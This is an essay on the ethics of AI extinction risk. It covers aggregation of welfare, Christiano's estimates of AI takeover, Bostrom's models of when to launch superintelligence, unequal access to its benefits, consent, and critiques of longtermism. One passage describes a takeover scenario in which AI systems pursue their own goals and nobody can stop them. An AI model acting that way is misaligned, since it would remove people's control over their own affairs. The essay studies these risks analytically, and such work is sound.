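### Can we compare one person's welfare with another's?

All of these calculations assume that a unit of welfare is the same size for everyone. If the winner's units in the ten-person policy are worth less than 0.6 of everyone else's, the gain of 30 amounts to less than 18 of the others' units, and the nine losers together lose more than the winner gains.

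The economist Lionel Robbins influentially doubted that we can compare different people's welfare, because we know our own feelings directly but can only infer other people's. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that we make these comparisons all the time, for example when we give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He says we do this by imagining ourselves with another person's circumstances and tastes. Harsanyi admits that we know little about the psychology involved and will often be wrong, but says that mistaken judgements can still be meaningful.

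Doubt about whether we can compare people's welfare is also a problem for critics of aggregation. Utilitarians need to compare *differences*, such as how much each of two people would gain from the same ticket. Maximin requires comparing *levels* to identify the worst-off person. Voorhoeve's principle uses both to measure the strength of a complaint. Rights require fewer comparisons, at least until two people's rights conflict.

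Harsanyi's defence is most convincing for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes among people we understand. He expects significant errors when we judge people from very different cultures and societies, and says we may have no way to tell whether admirers of very obscure art enjoy it as much as they claim. People living thousands of years from now, and conscious computers if there are any, would be much harder to judge. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* adds that Harsanyi's version also requires precise probabilities, which we often don't have. Death, severe pain and hunger are easier to compare despite such differences, so an argument for preventing them in the future needs less precise measurement than one that promises future people unimaginable happiness.

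## Does the case for reducing AI extinction risk need an appeal to humanity as a whole?

People who fear that AI could kill everyone can argue from the deaths of people now alive, without estimating how many people will ever live or how happy they will be. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the best-known example, a one-sentence statement signed by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, among others. The statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", and it doesn't mention future generations. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim about each person as much as about the species.

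Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, made the point more personal in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In the transcript that Wiblin (2026) introduces in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano tells the audience that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most of them. He sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and nobody can stop them.

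Christiano says that no model can supply a figure, but that building AI as fast as possible would make a takeover something like a coin flip. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These are estimates of takeover or loss of control, not extinction. Christiano thinks a takeover would be reasonably likely to kill many people, but he would consider it terrible even if nobody died, because people would lose control of their own affairs. On extinction, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calling a 10% risk "not unreasonable".

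### What is one percentage point worth?

Suppose a policy cuts the risk that AI kills everyone from 10% to 9%. Each of the 8 billion people alive today gains one percentage point in their chance of survival. That is 20,000 times what each citizen gains in Curran's example, where a philanthropist's money lowers everyone's risk by one in two million. For someone who would live another 40 years if AI didn't kill them, the policy adds 0.4 years of expected life, about five months. It also saves 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today.

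If each person loses less from the policy, perhaps through a short delay in useful products, than those five months are worth to them, everyone's prospects improve. We can see that the policy is worthwhile without adding one person's gain to another's. The views that reject aggregation disagree with each other only when a few people bear a heavy burden, for example if the policy uses money that would have saved ten dying patients.

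| How we weigh complaints | Small cost to everyone | Ten patients die |
|---|---|---|
| Add them all up | Policy | Policy |
| Ex ante, one at a time | Policy | Patients |
| Ex ante, adding the relevant ones | Policy | Policy, if a 1% risk of death is relevant |
| Ex post, one at a time | Policy | Patients |
| Ex post, adding the relevant ones | Policy | Policy, if a death discounted by 99% is relevant |

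If we compare complaints one at a time, the patients' are still the strongest, because each of them loses an almost certain chance of survival and nobody else loses more than one chance in a hundred. The 80 million expected deaths make no difference. This is the problem of the city under the volcano on the scale of the whole planet, and few people who sympathise with Curran's patients will want to accept this conclusion.

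Partial aggregation more readily lets many small risks outweigh a few deaths. Under Curran's sacrifice test, Harry ought to cross the road to the choking child because the danger to him is tiny. If cars killed one in every hundred people who crossed, he could probably stay put without doing wrong. If so, a 1% risk of death counts against a patient's death, and 8 billion such risks easily outweigh ten deaths. A stricter rule might ignore any complaint less than a tenth as strong as the strongest competing complaint, which would still favour the patients unless the policy removed the whole 10% risk.

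### Why a single donor still gives each person almost nothing

Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. If we count only the 8 billion people alive now, $100 would save 0.008 lives at the 0.1% risk they assumed, about a third of the 0.025 it saves through bednets. The two would be equal at a risk of about 0.3%. Christiano put the risk of loss of control at 15%. If every such event killed everyone, $100 would save 1.2 lives, 48 times the bednet figure. If only one in ten did, it would save 0.12 lives, nearly five times the bednet figure.

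So anyone who thinks the risk is well above 0.3%, and accepts the guess about what money can do, can prefer AI safety to bednets without counting future people. But they still need to add up small benefits across everyone alive today. At a 15% risk, a gift of $1 million saves 12,000 lives in expectation but improves each person's chance of survival by only about 1 in 670,000, which is three times the gain in Curran's example but still tiny. If Harry must accept a risk that small to save a child, the donor should apparently treat the patients.

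Suppose 6,700 donors each have $1 million, enough to save ten patients. If the reduction in extinction risk is proportional to spending, together they could cut that risk by one percentage point. A partial aggregationist who advises each donor separately will tell all of them to treat patients, which saves 67,000 people. The same adviser may tell a government with all $6.7 billion to fund AI safety, which saves 80 million people in expectation. Curran's idea of judging whole programmes together would remove this inconsistency if we could say which gifts belong to one programme. The appeal to each person's survival is therefore much stronger when addressed to governments, or to companies that each control a large part of the risk.

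### Very long lives

Someone who argues only from the interests of people alive now also has to count the benefits AI might bring them. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that some people alive today may have most of their expected welfare in the far future, because technology has a small chance of extending their lives enormously.

Their simplest case is a treatment that stops ageing. People could still die in accidents or of disease. At the death rate of Americans aged about 30, which is 0.13% a year, a person who didn't age could expect to live another 1/0.0013 years, or about 770. Some 94 of those years would fall within the next century and 676 after it. Without the treatment, the same person can expect 50 more years. If *q* is the chance that the treatment works for this person, the years beyond the next century outnumber the years within it when

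676*q* > 94*q* + 50(1 − *q*)

This holds if *q* is above about 8%. Gustafsson and Kosonen also describe a stronger version, in which the later years outnumber the earlier ones by 10,000 to one. Stopping ageing alone can't achieve that, so they turn to uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it on a computer. One long-lived upload may not be enough, since it would gradually lose its memories of the original person. The stronger version therefore depends on making a great many conscious copies and adding up their welfare as if it were the original person's. This applies to one person's copies the same kind of addition that critics reject between people. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept that it also leads to a one-person form of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which enough copies with lives barely worth living would be better for you than a few with excellent ones.

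They conclude that longtermism may follow even if only the strongest individual complaint counts, because people with a chance of a vast future have the most to lose. But this does little to justify the donor who passes over the dying patients. A patient who dies also loses the whole chance of a vast future, while the policy gives everyone else a hundredth of theirs. Longer lives increase both complaints in the same proportion, unless the patients are too old or ill to live until the treatment exists.

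The possibility of long life can also favour taking risks. Gustafsson and Kosonen say that their kind of longtermist would accept more existential risk from AI, because faster progress makes life extension more likely to arrive in time. A 30-year-old with a 10% chance of getting the anti-ageing treatment can expect to live 122 more years. If faster AI development raises that chance to 11%, they can expect about 129. This person would benefit from the faster development even if it brought a 5% risk of everyone dying at once. Bostrom has modelled this trade-off in more detail. Leaving out future people avoids disputes about population ethics, but it also removes the strongest reason to choose safety over speed.

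### What would be lost besides 8 billion lives?

Counting deaths also can't explain why extinction would be much worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone. Mogensen notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference from extinction is that other people will outlive them. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes equivalence views, on which extinction is bad only because of how it happens, from further-loss views, on which the end of humanity is an additional loss. A third group, the pro-extinctionists, would welcome the result.

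Finneron-Burns gives a contractualist reason to doubt that extinction involves a further loss beyond the harm to existing people. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause them psychological trauma. A contractualist can accept only the last two. On this view, we wrong people when we ignore their interests. If we follow a principle that lets us leave someone uncreated, that person never exists to bear a burden, so we have ignored nobody's interests. An AI catastrophe would wrong each of the 8 billion people it killed and nobody else. If everyone freely decided to have no children, and nobody suffered because of it, it seems that extinction would wrong no one.

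Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply with an idea from Parfit's last work that existing can be good for people even though it isn't *better* for them than never existing, so by not creating them we fail to provide a benefit. Finneron-Burns had objected that a similar view would paralyse us, because almost everything we do affects who is born, so people who might have existed could reject nearly any principle. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that a claim to the benefit of existing needn't be as strong as an existing person's claim. That seems a fair answer, but it gives longtermists little help against Curran, because if the claims of possible people are weaker, they can outweigh a dying patient's only by being numerous.

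In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that extinction would involve a further loss, beyond the sum of happy lives it would prevent. Frick contrasts the view that we should increase the number of happy lives with the view that humanity itself has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. We respond properly to such value by protecting the thing that has it, which doesn't require making more of it. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can want to preserve without wanting more sphinxes. Frick's view also explains why it matters that humanity lasts. Trillions of happy lives add up to the same sum whether people live them all at once or over a million years, but humanity survives longer in the second case.

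This argument openly appeals to humanity as a whole. It doesn't rely on the enormous population estimates, so they can't make a one in two million chance of saving humanity more important than it looks. But Frick takes no position on how strong our reasons to preserve humanity are, so we can't use the argument to work out how many patients one percentage point of extinction risk is worth.

Finneron-Burns also argues that humanity is less like the Sphinx than like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old. If 'humanity' just means human beings, valuing those who exist doesn't commit us to creating more, and we could let the species die out. If it means something greater, such as the capacity for reason, art and morality, machines might carry it on without us. Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that we should engineer our own extinction to make room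 for artificial beings with much better lives. Frick thinks humanity's value gives us reason to keep it flourishing, not merely alive, but some AI takeovers might leave flourishing machines. To count that as a loss, we need to care specifically about human beings. Finneron-Burns suggests that we do, because we feel a kinship with our own species.

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, considers what people alive now would lose if humanity were going to end. Suppose you will live a normal span, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent, and few would weigh the end of love and creativity against the end of torture and genocide to decide whether the news was good or bad. People would feel dismay, and much of what they do would seem less worthwhile. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer, for instance, might not find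 one in time, and even an immediate cure would help patients for only a short time.

Scheffler also considers an infertility scenario without violent deaths, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. No baby has been born for 25 years, and the last people are growing old. He expects that they would find it hard to go on valuing things, although we remain fairly calm knowing that everyone now alive will die some day. He concludes from this contrast that, in one respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

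The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the published lectures in Boston Review, doubts this comparison. We couldn't value anything without oxygen either, but oxygen doesn't matter more to us than our friends. A fairer test would be whether we would let everyone we love die today to prevent an extinction that would otherwise come after they had lived full lives. Johnston also points out that we might need only a few generations of successors.

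Even so, if Scheffler is right, the count of deaths leaves out the stake that each living person has in there being later people. An old woman with little of her own life left to lose has this stake too, whether or not she knows what is coming. Scheffler argues that we wouldn't want a drug that gave us a false belief in humanity's future, because our activities would then only *seem* to matter. A researcher who spends three years on a cure, shortly before AI kills everyone, would therefore have lost something even if the end came without warning.

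### Who takes the risk, and who agreed to it?

Even if everyone faces the same risk of death, some people may have reason to complain, because the gains from taking that risk can be divided very unequally. Suppose an AI project adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction. If it succeeds, the richest 80 million people, 1% of the world's population, can buy a treatment that gives them 50 more years each, after subtracting their own share of the risk. Everyone else gets nothing and loses 0.4 years of expected life.

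The winners gain 4 billion years and the other 7.92 billion people lose about 3.2 billion, so the project raises the sum although 99% of people lose. Even the anti-aggregative views support it. If we compare complaints one at a time, a rich person's complaint about missing 50 years is far stronger than anyone's complaint about losing five months. Partial aggregation gives the same answer whether or not a five-month loss is relevant to a 50-year gain, because the winners' gains are larger even when we add up all the losses. A prioritarian would object if the winners were so well off that a year counted about a fifth less for them than for the others.

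Someone who believes in rights can object more directly that the developers expose billions of people to a risk of death without asking them. Driving is usually defended on the grounds that the people at risk also get much of the benefit. That defence fails when most of the benefit goes to those who build or own the technology. If everyone shared the project's net gain equally, each person would gain about five weeks, and nobody's prospects would be worse. But they still wouldn't have consented, and a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling adult merely because the expected benefits outweigh the risks.

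Unanimous consent can't be the standard, though, because one refusal would stop every project that puts the public at any risk. A person with a fatal illness might also say that she never agreed to wait for a cure. Defenders of rights can answer that delay leaves her with a disease she already has, while the project brings a new danger to people who were safe from it. Utilitarians will reply that this distinction matters little to the person who dies.

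Governments usually decide whether to accept risks such as nuclear power on behalf of the people exposed, who can vote them out. This substitute for consent works badly for the risk of extinction from AI, because a government answers at most to its own citizens and the catastrophe would kill everyone else as well. The 2023 statement says the risk should be a global priority, and Christiano's third lecture calls for shared safety standards and international coordination to control it. Such coordination might lower the risk to each person, but it would come closer to consent only if countries that don't build the systems also had a say in how much risk is acceptable.

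## What does an average over everyone alive conceal?

In 2003, Bostrom wrote that anyone who cares only about people alive now must balance speed against safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he tries to find that balance. He asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if it might kill them all but might also stop them ageing. He leaves out future generations and digital minds, so the huge population estimates don't affect his results. Those results are mostly averages over 8 billion people, who have very different amounts to gain and lose.

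Bostrom compares superintelligence to a risky heart operation for a patient who will die without it. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is misleading, because people who refuse to play Russian roulette are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and everyone else will follow within decades. But the heart patient who risks dying is also the one who may gain extra years, while among 8 billion people the risk and the extra years may fall to different people.

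### A 97% risk of death

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence is launched, medicine might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, a person could expect to live roughly another 1,400 years.

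If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The formula works for any gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest risk worth taking would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

The risk here is death rather than loss of control. Bostrom notes that people might survive the launch of a superintelligence with the wrong aims, so the tolerable chance of launching one could be even higher than 97%. Christiano, who thinks an AI takeover would be terrible even if nobody died, would presumably object that counting life-years leaves out much of what he fears.

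### How long is it worth waiting?

A patient might postpone an operation until surgeons have a safer method. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but one person in forty dies during each year of waiting. We can rearrange his formula for the best launch date into a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

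Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one, and *r* measures how fast the risk is falling. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the rule is to launch when the risk falls to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing an 81% chance of a much longer life, so the loss from waiting would be about as large as the gain.

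Reducing the risk from 50% to 19% takes 9.4 years. The best delay is shorter if research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about the distant future, so he discounts later years by 3% a year. Life after a successful launch may be better, so he tries making it twice as good. Finally, most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he makes each extra year count for less than the one before. With his medium setting, a life twice as long is worth only about 1.67 times as much.

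| What the model counts | Highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never to launch | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| The same, with later years discounted | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also, life becomes twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Also, people dislike risk | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

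The delays are Bostrom's and assume that safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. The risks in the second column follow from his assumptions. Discounting makes the largest difference to these risks, because at 3% a year a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth less than twice as much as one of 40. The 97% figure therefore depends on people caring as much about their thousandth year as about next year. The delays change less, and none in the table is longer than twelve years.

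In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to test. The best plan is then often to build the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, the risk starts at 20% and developers could skip a five-year wait for the technology. The best plan there is to skip the wait and then pause for 1.3 years.

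All this assumes that, without superintelligence, people will keep dying at roughly the present rate. Bostrom accepts that if medicine could soon slow ageing by other means, it might make sense to wait 50 years. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complains that he never estimates how likely this is, though it could greatly change the answer. Elsewhere in the discussion, Bostrom replies that longevity research has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. This is a reasonable guess, but the paper tests how much such a breakthrough would matter without giving it a probability.

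### Sixty years left, or five

A person's age greatly affects which risks are worth taking. The next table returns to the case in which a successful launch gives everyone 20 more years. The 33% is Bostrom's figure, and the other figures are illustrations calculated with his formula.

| Years left without superintelligence | Years left if the launch succeeds | Highest risk worth taking | Expected years if the risk is 30% |
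|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 25% | 56 |
| 40 (the average) | 60 | 33% | 42 |
| 5 | 25 | 80% | 17.5 |

At a 30% risk, average life expectancy rises by two years, but the person with 60 years left loses four years while the person with five years left more than triples their life expectancy. At any risk between 25% and 80%, the first person should oppose the launch and the second should favor it, even though success would give both the same number of extra years.

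With a larger gain, people with different life expectancies would accept almost the same risk, but they would still disagree about when to launch. If success means 1,400 years of life for everyone, the person with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 96% rather than never launch, and the person with five years left should accept up to 99.6%. Suppose the risk is 50% now and falls by a tenth each year. If we put each person's own death rate into the launch rule, the person with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%, while the person with five years left should want an immediate launch. If the world waits 9.4 years, which is best for the average person, the person with five years left has only a 15% chance of living to see the launch.

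The real conflict is probably sharper, because this calculation treats each person's chance of dying as the same every year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 1% chance of dying in the next 13 years, so they lose very little by waiting for safer AI.

Bostrom recognises that age affects who wants to wait. He worries that if the people who control the launch are never very old or very ill, each new group might find reasons to postpone it again. He also considers whether family ties would reduce the conflict, but thinks their effects roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake while they might accept more risk for hers.

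### One person in ten gets the medicine

So far, a successful launch has given everyone the treatment. Now suppose that only one person in ten gets it, the other nine keep their 40 years, and the launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone. This example also applies Bostrom's formula to a case that isn't in his paper.

| | Without a launch | With a launch |
|---|---|---|
| The person who gets the medicine | 40 years | 700 years |
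| Each of the other nine | 40 years | 20 years |
| Average of all ten | 40 years | 88 years |

The launch more than doubles average life expectancy but halves it for nine people in ten, who take a 50% risk of death and get nothing in return. Giving priority to the worse off may not protect them. Scoring each person's expected years by their square root still favors the launch, though scoring them by their logarithm favors not launching.

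It matters whether people know in advance who will get the medicine. If a fair lottery after the launch decides, everyone has the same prospects, and each person's life expectancy rises to 88 years. Judged in advance, the launch is good for all ten people, even though nine of them will get nothing from it. If only the rich can pay, people already have a good idea which group they will be in, so the average describes nobody's prospects.

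A forum user called smith sfu ca asks why we should assume that everyone gets a longer life, citing obstacles such as unequal access, capture by elites and the exclusion of whole countries. The user imagines that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires benefit. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours if the launch were safe, so even a tiny risk would make the average fall. Judging the launch by the average would therefore protect the majority from almost any risk, but this protection disappears quickly as more people benefit. At a 50% risk, the average rises if just 3% of people get the treatment.

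But new medicines often become cheaper, and superintelligence might make this one very cheap. If the other nine got the treatment ten years after the first person, their life expectancy would be about 550 years even with the 50% risk, because most of them would live long enough to receive it. A delay therefore matters far less to the average person than permanent exclusion, though someone with five years left would probably die before receiving the treatment.

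Bostrom acknowledges that the leading country's citizens might benefit more than other people, and that those who take part in the launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. He leaves these questions outside the scope of his paper, which deals with distribution only where it is closely tied to timing. That is a legitimate limit, but it means his life expectancy figures apply to people who can count on getting the medicine, and he doesn't estimate how many people that is.

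Some commenters fear outcomes worse than missing out. One argues that if a few powerful people control superintelligence, everyone else could end up in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. Another replies that nobody would have an economic reason to do this once machines do every job better than people, and the first answers that powerful people also want to dominate others. Bostrom's model does not include such an outcome, since its worst outcome is an early death.

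### A planner who looks at average income

Economists had already studied a similar trade-off using income. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when we should continue rapid progress in AI, given that it might greatly increase economic growth or cause human extinction. According to Markus' Academy (2023), a webinar series that hosted a lecture on the work, a "social planner" decides whether to use AI. Economists often use this imaginary official, who chooses whatever is best for society as a whole.

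Bostrom describes Jones's planner as a utilitarian who decides how long to run an AI that raises growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. He reports that the best duration depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and that the planner can accept a much higher total risk if AI also reduces ordinary deaths.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units and AI would make everyone ten times richer. If value rises with the logarithm of income, a year would be worth about 8.3 units, and the planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%. If extra income loses its value faster, so that even unlimited wealth could add only one more unit, the limit falls to 13%, and no amount of growth could raise it above 14%. But if AI also doubled everyone's remaining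 years, the limit would rise from 13% to 57%, because people who are already comfortable can value an extra year of good life far more than extra money.

Average income hides the same kind of inequality as average life expectancy. Suppose one person in ten becomes 91 times as rich and the other nine stay as they are, so that average income still rises tenfold. On the logarithmic scale, the highest acceptable risk falls from 28% to 7%. A planner who assumed that everyone shared the growth equally would accept four times as much risk as they should. Even the 7% is an average, and the nine people who gain nothing have no reason to accept any risk.

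Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's work by adding growth from sources other than AI and the possibility that a pause makes AI safer. According to a 2025 update, a coding error had affected the results for pauses, and the corrected version finds a pause worthwhile in some cases where the original did not. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which studies how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety work will be, cites both Jones and Bostrom.

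### Does priority for the worse off favour speed?

Critics of totals often want to give more weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this would make the best launch date earlier, because old and sick people can't wait long for a safer launch. People with a poor quality of life also have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. In his example where a successful launch adds 20 years of life, someone whose life would also become twice as good should accept a risk of up to 67%, compared with 33% for someone who would only live longer.

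People in poor countries can expect to die sooner, on average, than people in rich countries, so they have less time to wait. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom argues that this narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy without closing it.

This argument depends on what makes someone badly off. If it is having few years left, old people get extra weight and the launch should come sooner, but if it is having lived few years so far, young people get the extra weight. Bostrom rejects the second idea with an example of two people, aged 10 and 20, with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30. The only available dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just from having lived less so far. He thinks it more plausible to compare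 their total lifespans, which would be the same without treatment.

What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view is a more serious challenge. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little, just as there is no point in pouring more water into a full cup. The 1,400 years then lose most of their value, although a better quality of life would still count. An early launch also threatens young people, who may never reach 70, while people over 70 have little to lose or gain in years. Bostrom agrees that this view would make the best launch date significantly later.

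He answers that people may think 70 years is enough because old age now usually brings illness, pain and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that people over 70 still value their lives, even in poor health. It doesn't settle whether a 20-year-old has a stronger claim than an 80-year-old to the next ten years, even if both would enjoy them.

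The prioritarian argument for speed also depends on who will have access to the benefits, a question that Bostrom sets aside. A poor person has more to gain from a successful launch only if they get the medicine or the better life that comes with it. If they get neither, they face the same risk of death as everyone else for no benefit, and giving them extra weight is a reason to delay. The argument is safer for old people who can afford treatment, since they have reason to hurry even if the benefits aren't shared more widely.

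### Is a 97% risk like killing 97% of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. A commenter on the forum objected that if a 97% chance of killing everyone is acceptable, then on the same formula it is also acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is 42 years either way, slightly more than the 40 years expected without a launch. The commenter expects nearly everyone to find the certain killing of 97% abhorrent.

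The commenter adds that the first deal is worse if we care even slightly about future generations. Under the second, about 240 million people survive and can have descendants, while under the first there is a 97% chance that nobody survives. So anyone horrified by the second deal should be at least as horrified by the first.

Bostrom replies in the same discussion that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out distribution and the declining value of extra years. He also suggests that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally good. He points out that choosing the victims at random would give everyone an equal chance but lead to very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians would count against it.

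The last point is right, and it resembles the case of Ann and Bob, who can have either the same luck or opposite luck on one coin toss. An egalitarian may prefer a risk that everyone shares to a certainty that most people die and a few live for centuries. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress is less convincing here. Developers who launched a system they expected to kill everyone would be doing something to those people, and couldn't easily describe it as allowing progress.

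The commenter also notes that in later versions of the model, launching can still be optimal when the risk is large. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. The equivalent is a plan in which about one person in three is certain to die so that the rest can live much longer. Few people would agree to this either, although the average would rise to 774 years. The comparison shows that a higher average isn't enough to justify a shared risk of 32%, though it doesn't prove that taking the risk is wrong.

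### What else do people alive today want?

Several critics object that even people who exist now care about more than their own lifespans. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, writes in the forum discussion that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Scheffler's thought experiments support this, since they suggest that people would be dismayed to learn that humanity would end soon after their own deaths.

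Bostrom replies that he wouldn't defend the ethical view behind the model as the correct one. He sees it as a possible part of a more complex view, or as one party in a "moral parliament", where someone unsure which moral theory is right gives weight to several. He thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies on its own.

A little concern for later generations would change the result considerably. One commenter recalculated the launch dates for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for everyone who might come later. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, they should wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live about 1,008 years rather than 1,120, and the risk of extinction at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Life expectancy falls quite slowly as the launch is delayed past the date that maximizes it, so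 people can make the launch much safer by giving up a modest share of their own expected years.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Full speed ahead!*. He finds Bostrom's conclusions reckless and accuses him of protecting himself with a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can always say that he was only calculating what one moral view implies. Bostrom states that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and he lists many ways in which a pause could go wrong. But he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson, so it is fair to ask whether that lesson would hold under a wider view of what matters.

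Häggström doubts that people's real preferences resemble those in the model. He thinks an average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and would not answer 95%, or even 1%. This is a guess rather than a survey result, but it raises a problem. Anyone who launched on the basis of such calculations would be imposing a gamble on people who might refuse it, on the grounds that it is good for them.

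Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar complaint on the forum by saying that we can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who ought to make it.

The launch in which only one person in ten gets the medicine is better on average, but nine in ten would vote against it if people knew who would get the medicine and voted in their own interests. A vote could also block something that matters enormously to a minority. If a launch would add 20 years to every life but had a 50% chance of killing everyone, anyone with more than 20 years left should vote against it. They would outvote a person with five years left, whose life expectancy would rise to twelve and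 a half years with the launch.

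## Does concern for humanity's future draw money and attention from people harmed now?

Even if longtermists' calculations are right, believing them might have bad effects. Crary argues that longtermism "diverts attention from current misery" and protects the economic arrangements that cause much of it. To assess this, we need some idea of what donors, voters and governments would have done without longtermist arguments.

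### The charge

Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and at first concentrated on global poverty and factory farming. Crary thinks longtermism appeals to rich donors because it invites them to save the world without asking how they made their money. She also objects to philanthropy on this scale because tax exemptions for private charities take large sums out of public budgets. Voters then lose their say over how the money is spent, and the foundations are accountable to almost nobody.

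Émile Torres makes a harsher charge in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. Torres says that if longtermists could either lift a billion people out of extreme poverty or benefit 10 billion of the 10²³ people who might one day live in our part of the universe, they would obviously choose the second. Nobody has this choice, since we can't reliably benefit 10 billion people in the distant future. But Torres thinks the attitude behind such a choice explains longtermism's popularity among the wealthy, because it excuses them from worrying much about poverty or climate change and lets them believe they are better people for worrying about something else.

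Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach are more sympathetic to the philosophers. They don't doubt the philosophers' good intentions, but in Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022) they describe how companies could exploit them. In their example, a billionaire's technology does some harm now and might wipe out humanity later. The public may demand rules against the present harm, which would reduce profits. The billionaire can make that demand less likely by paying for research on the distant danger and promising enormous benefits. People may then assume that somebody is dealing with the big threat and put up with the smaller ones.

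Kaspersen and Wallach believe that AI developers and investors already use concern for humanity's future to draw money and attention from people harmed now. They point out that institutes studying the existential risks of advanced AI get much of their funding from billionaires who are also building AI, while research on harmful uses of today's systems is very hard to fund. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the diversion is deliberate, because someone who sincerely thought AI might kill everyone could also fund safety research and try to build the technology before a less careful rival did.

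### 'Mere ripples'

Critics often rely on two passages by longtermist philosophers. The older, from a 2002 paper by Bostrom, discusses the worst disasters in history, including the Black Death and both world wars. As Torres quotes it, Bostrom calls these events tragic for the people immediately affected, but says that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, "even the worst of these catastrophes are mere ripples". Torres argues that longtermists who talk like this trivialise past atrocities and give themselves an excuse to minimise future ones.

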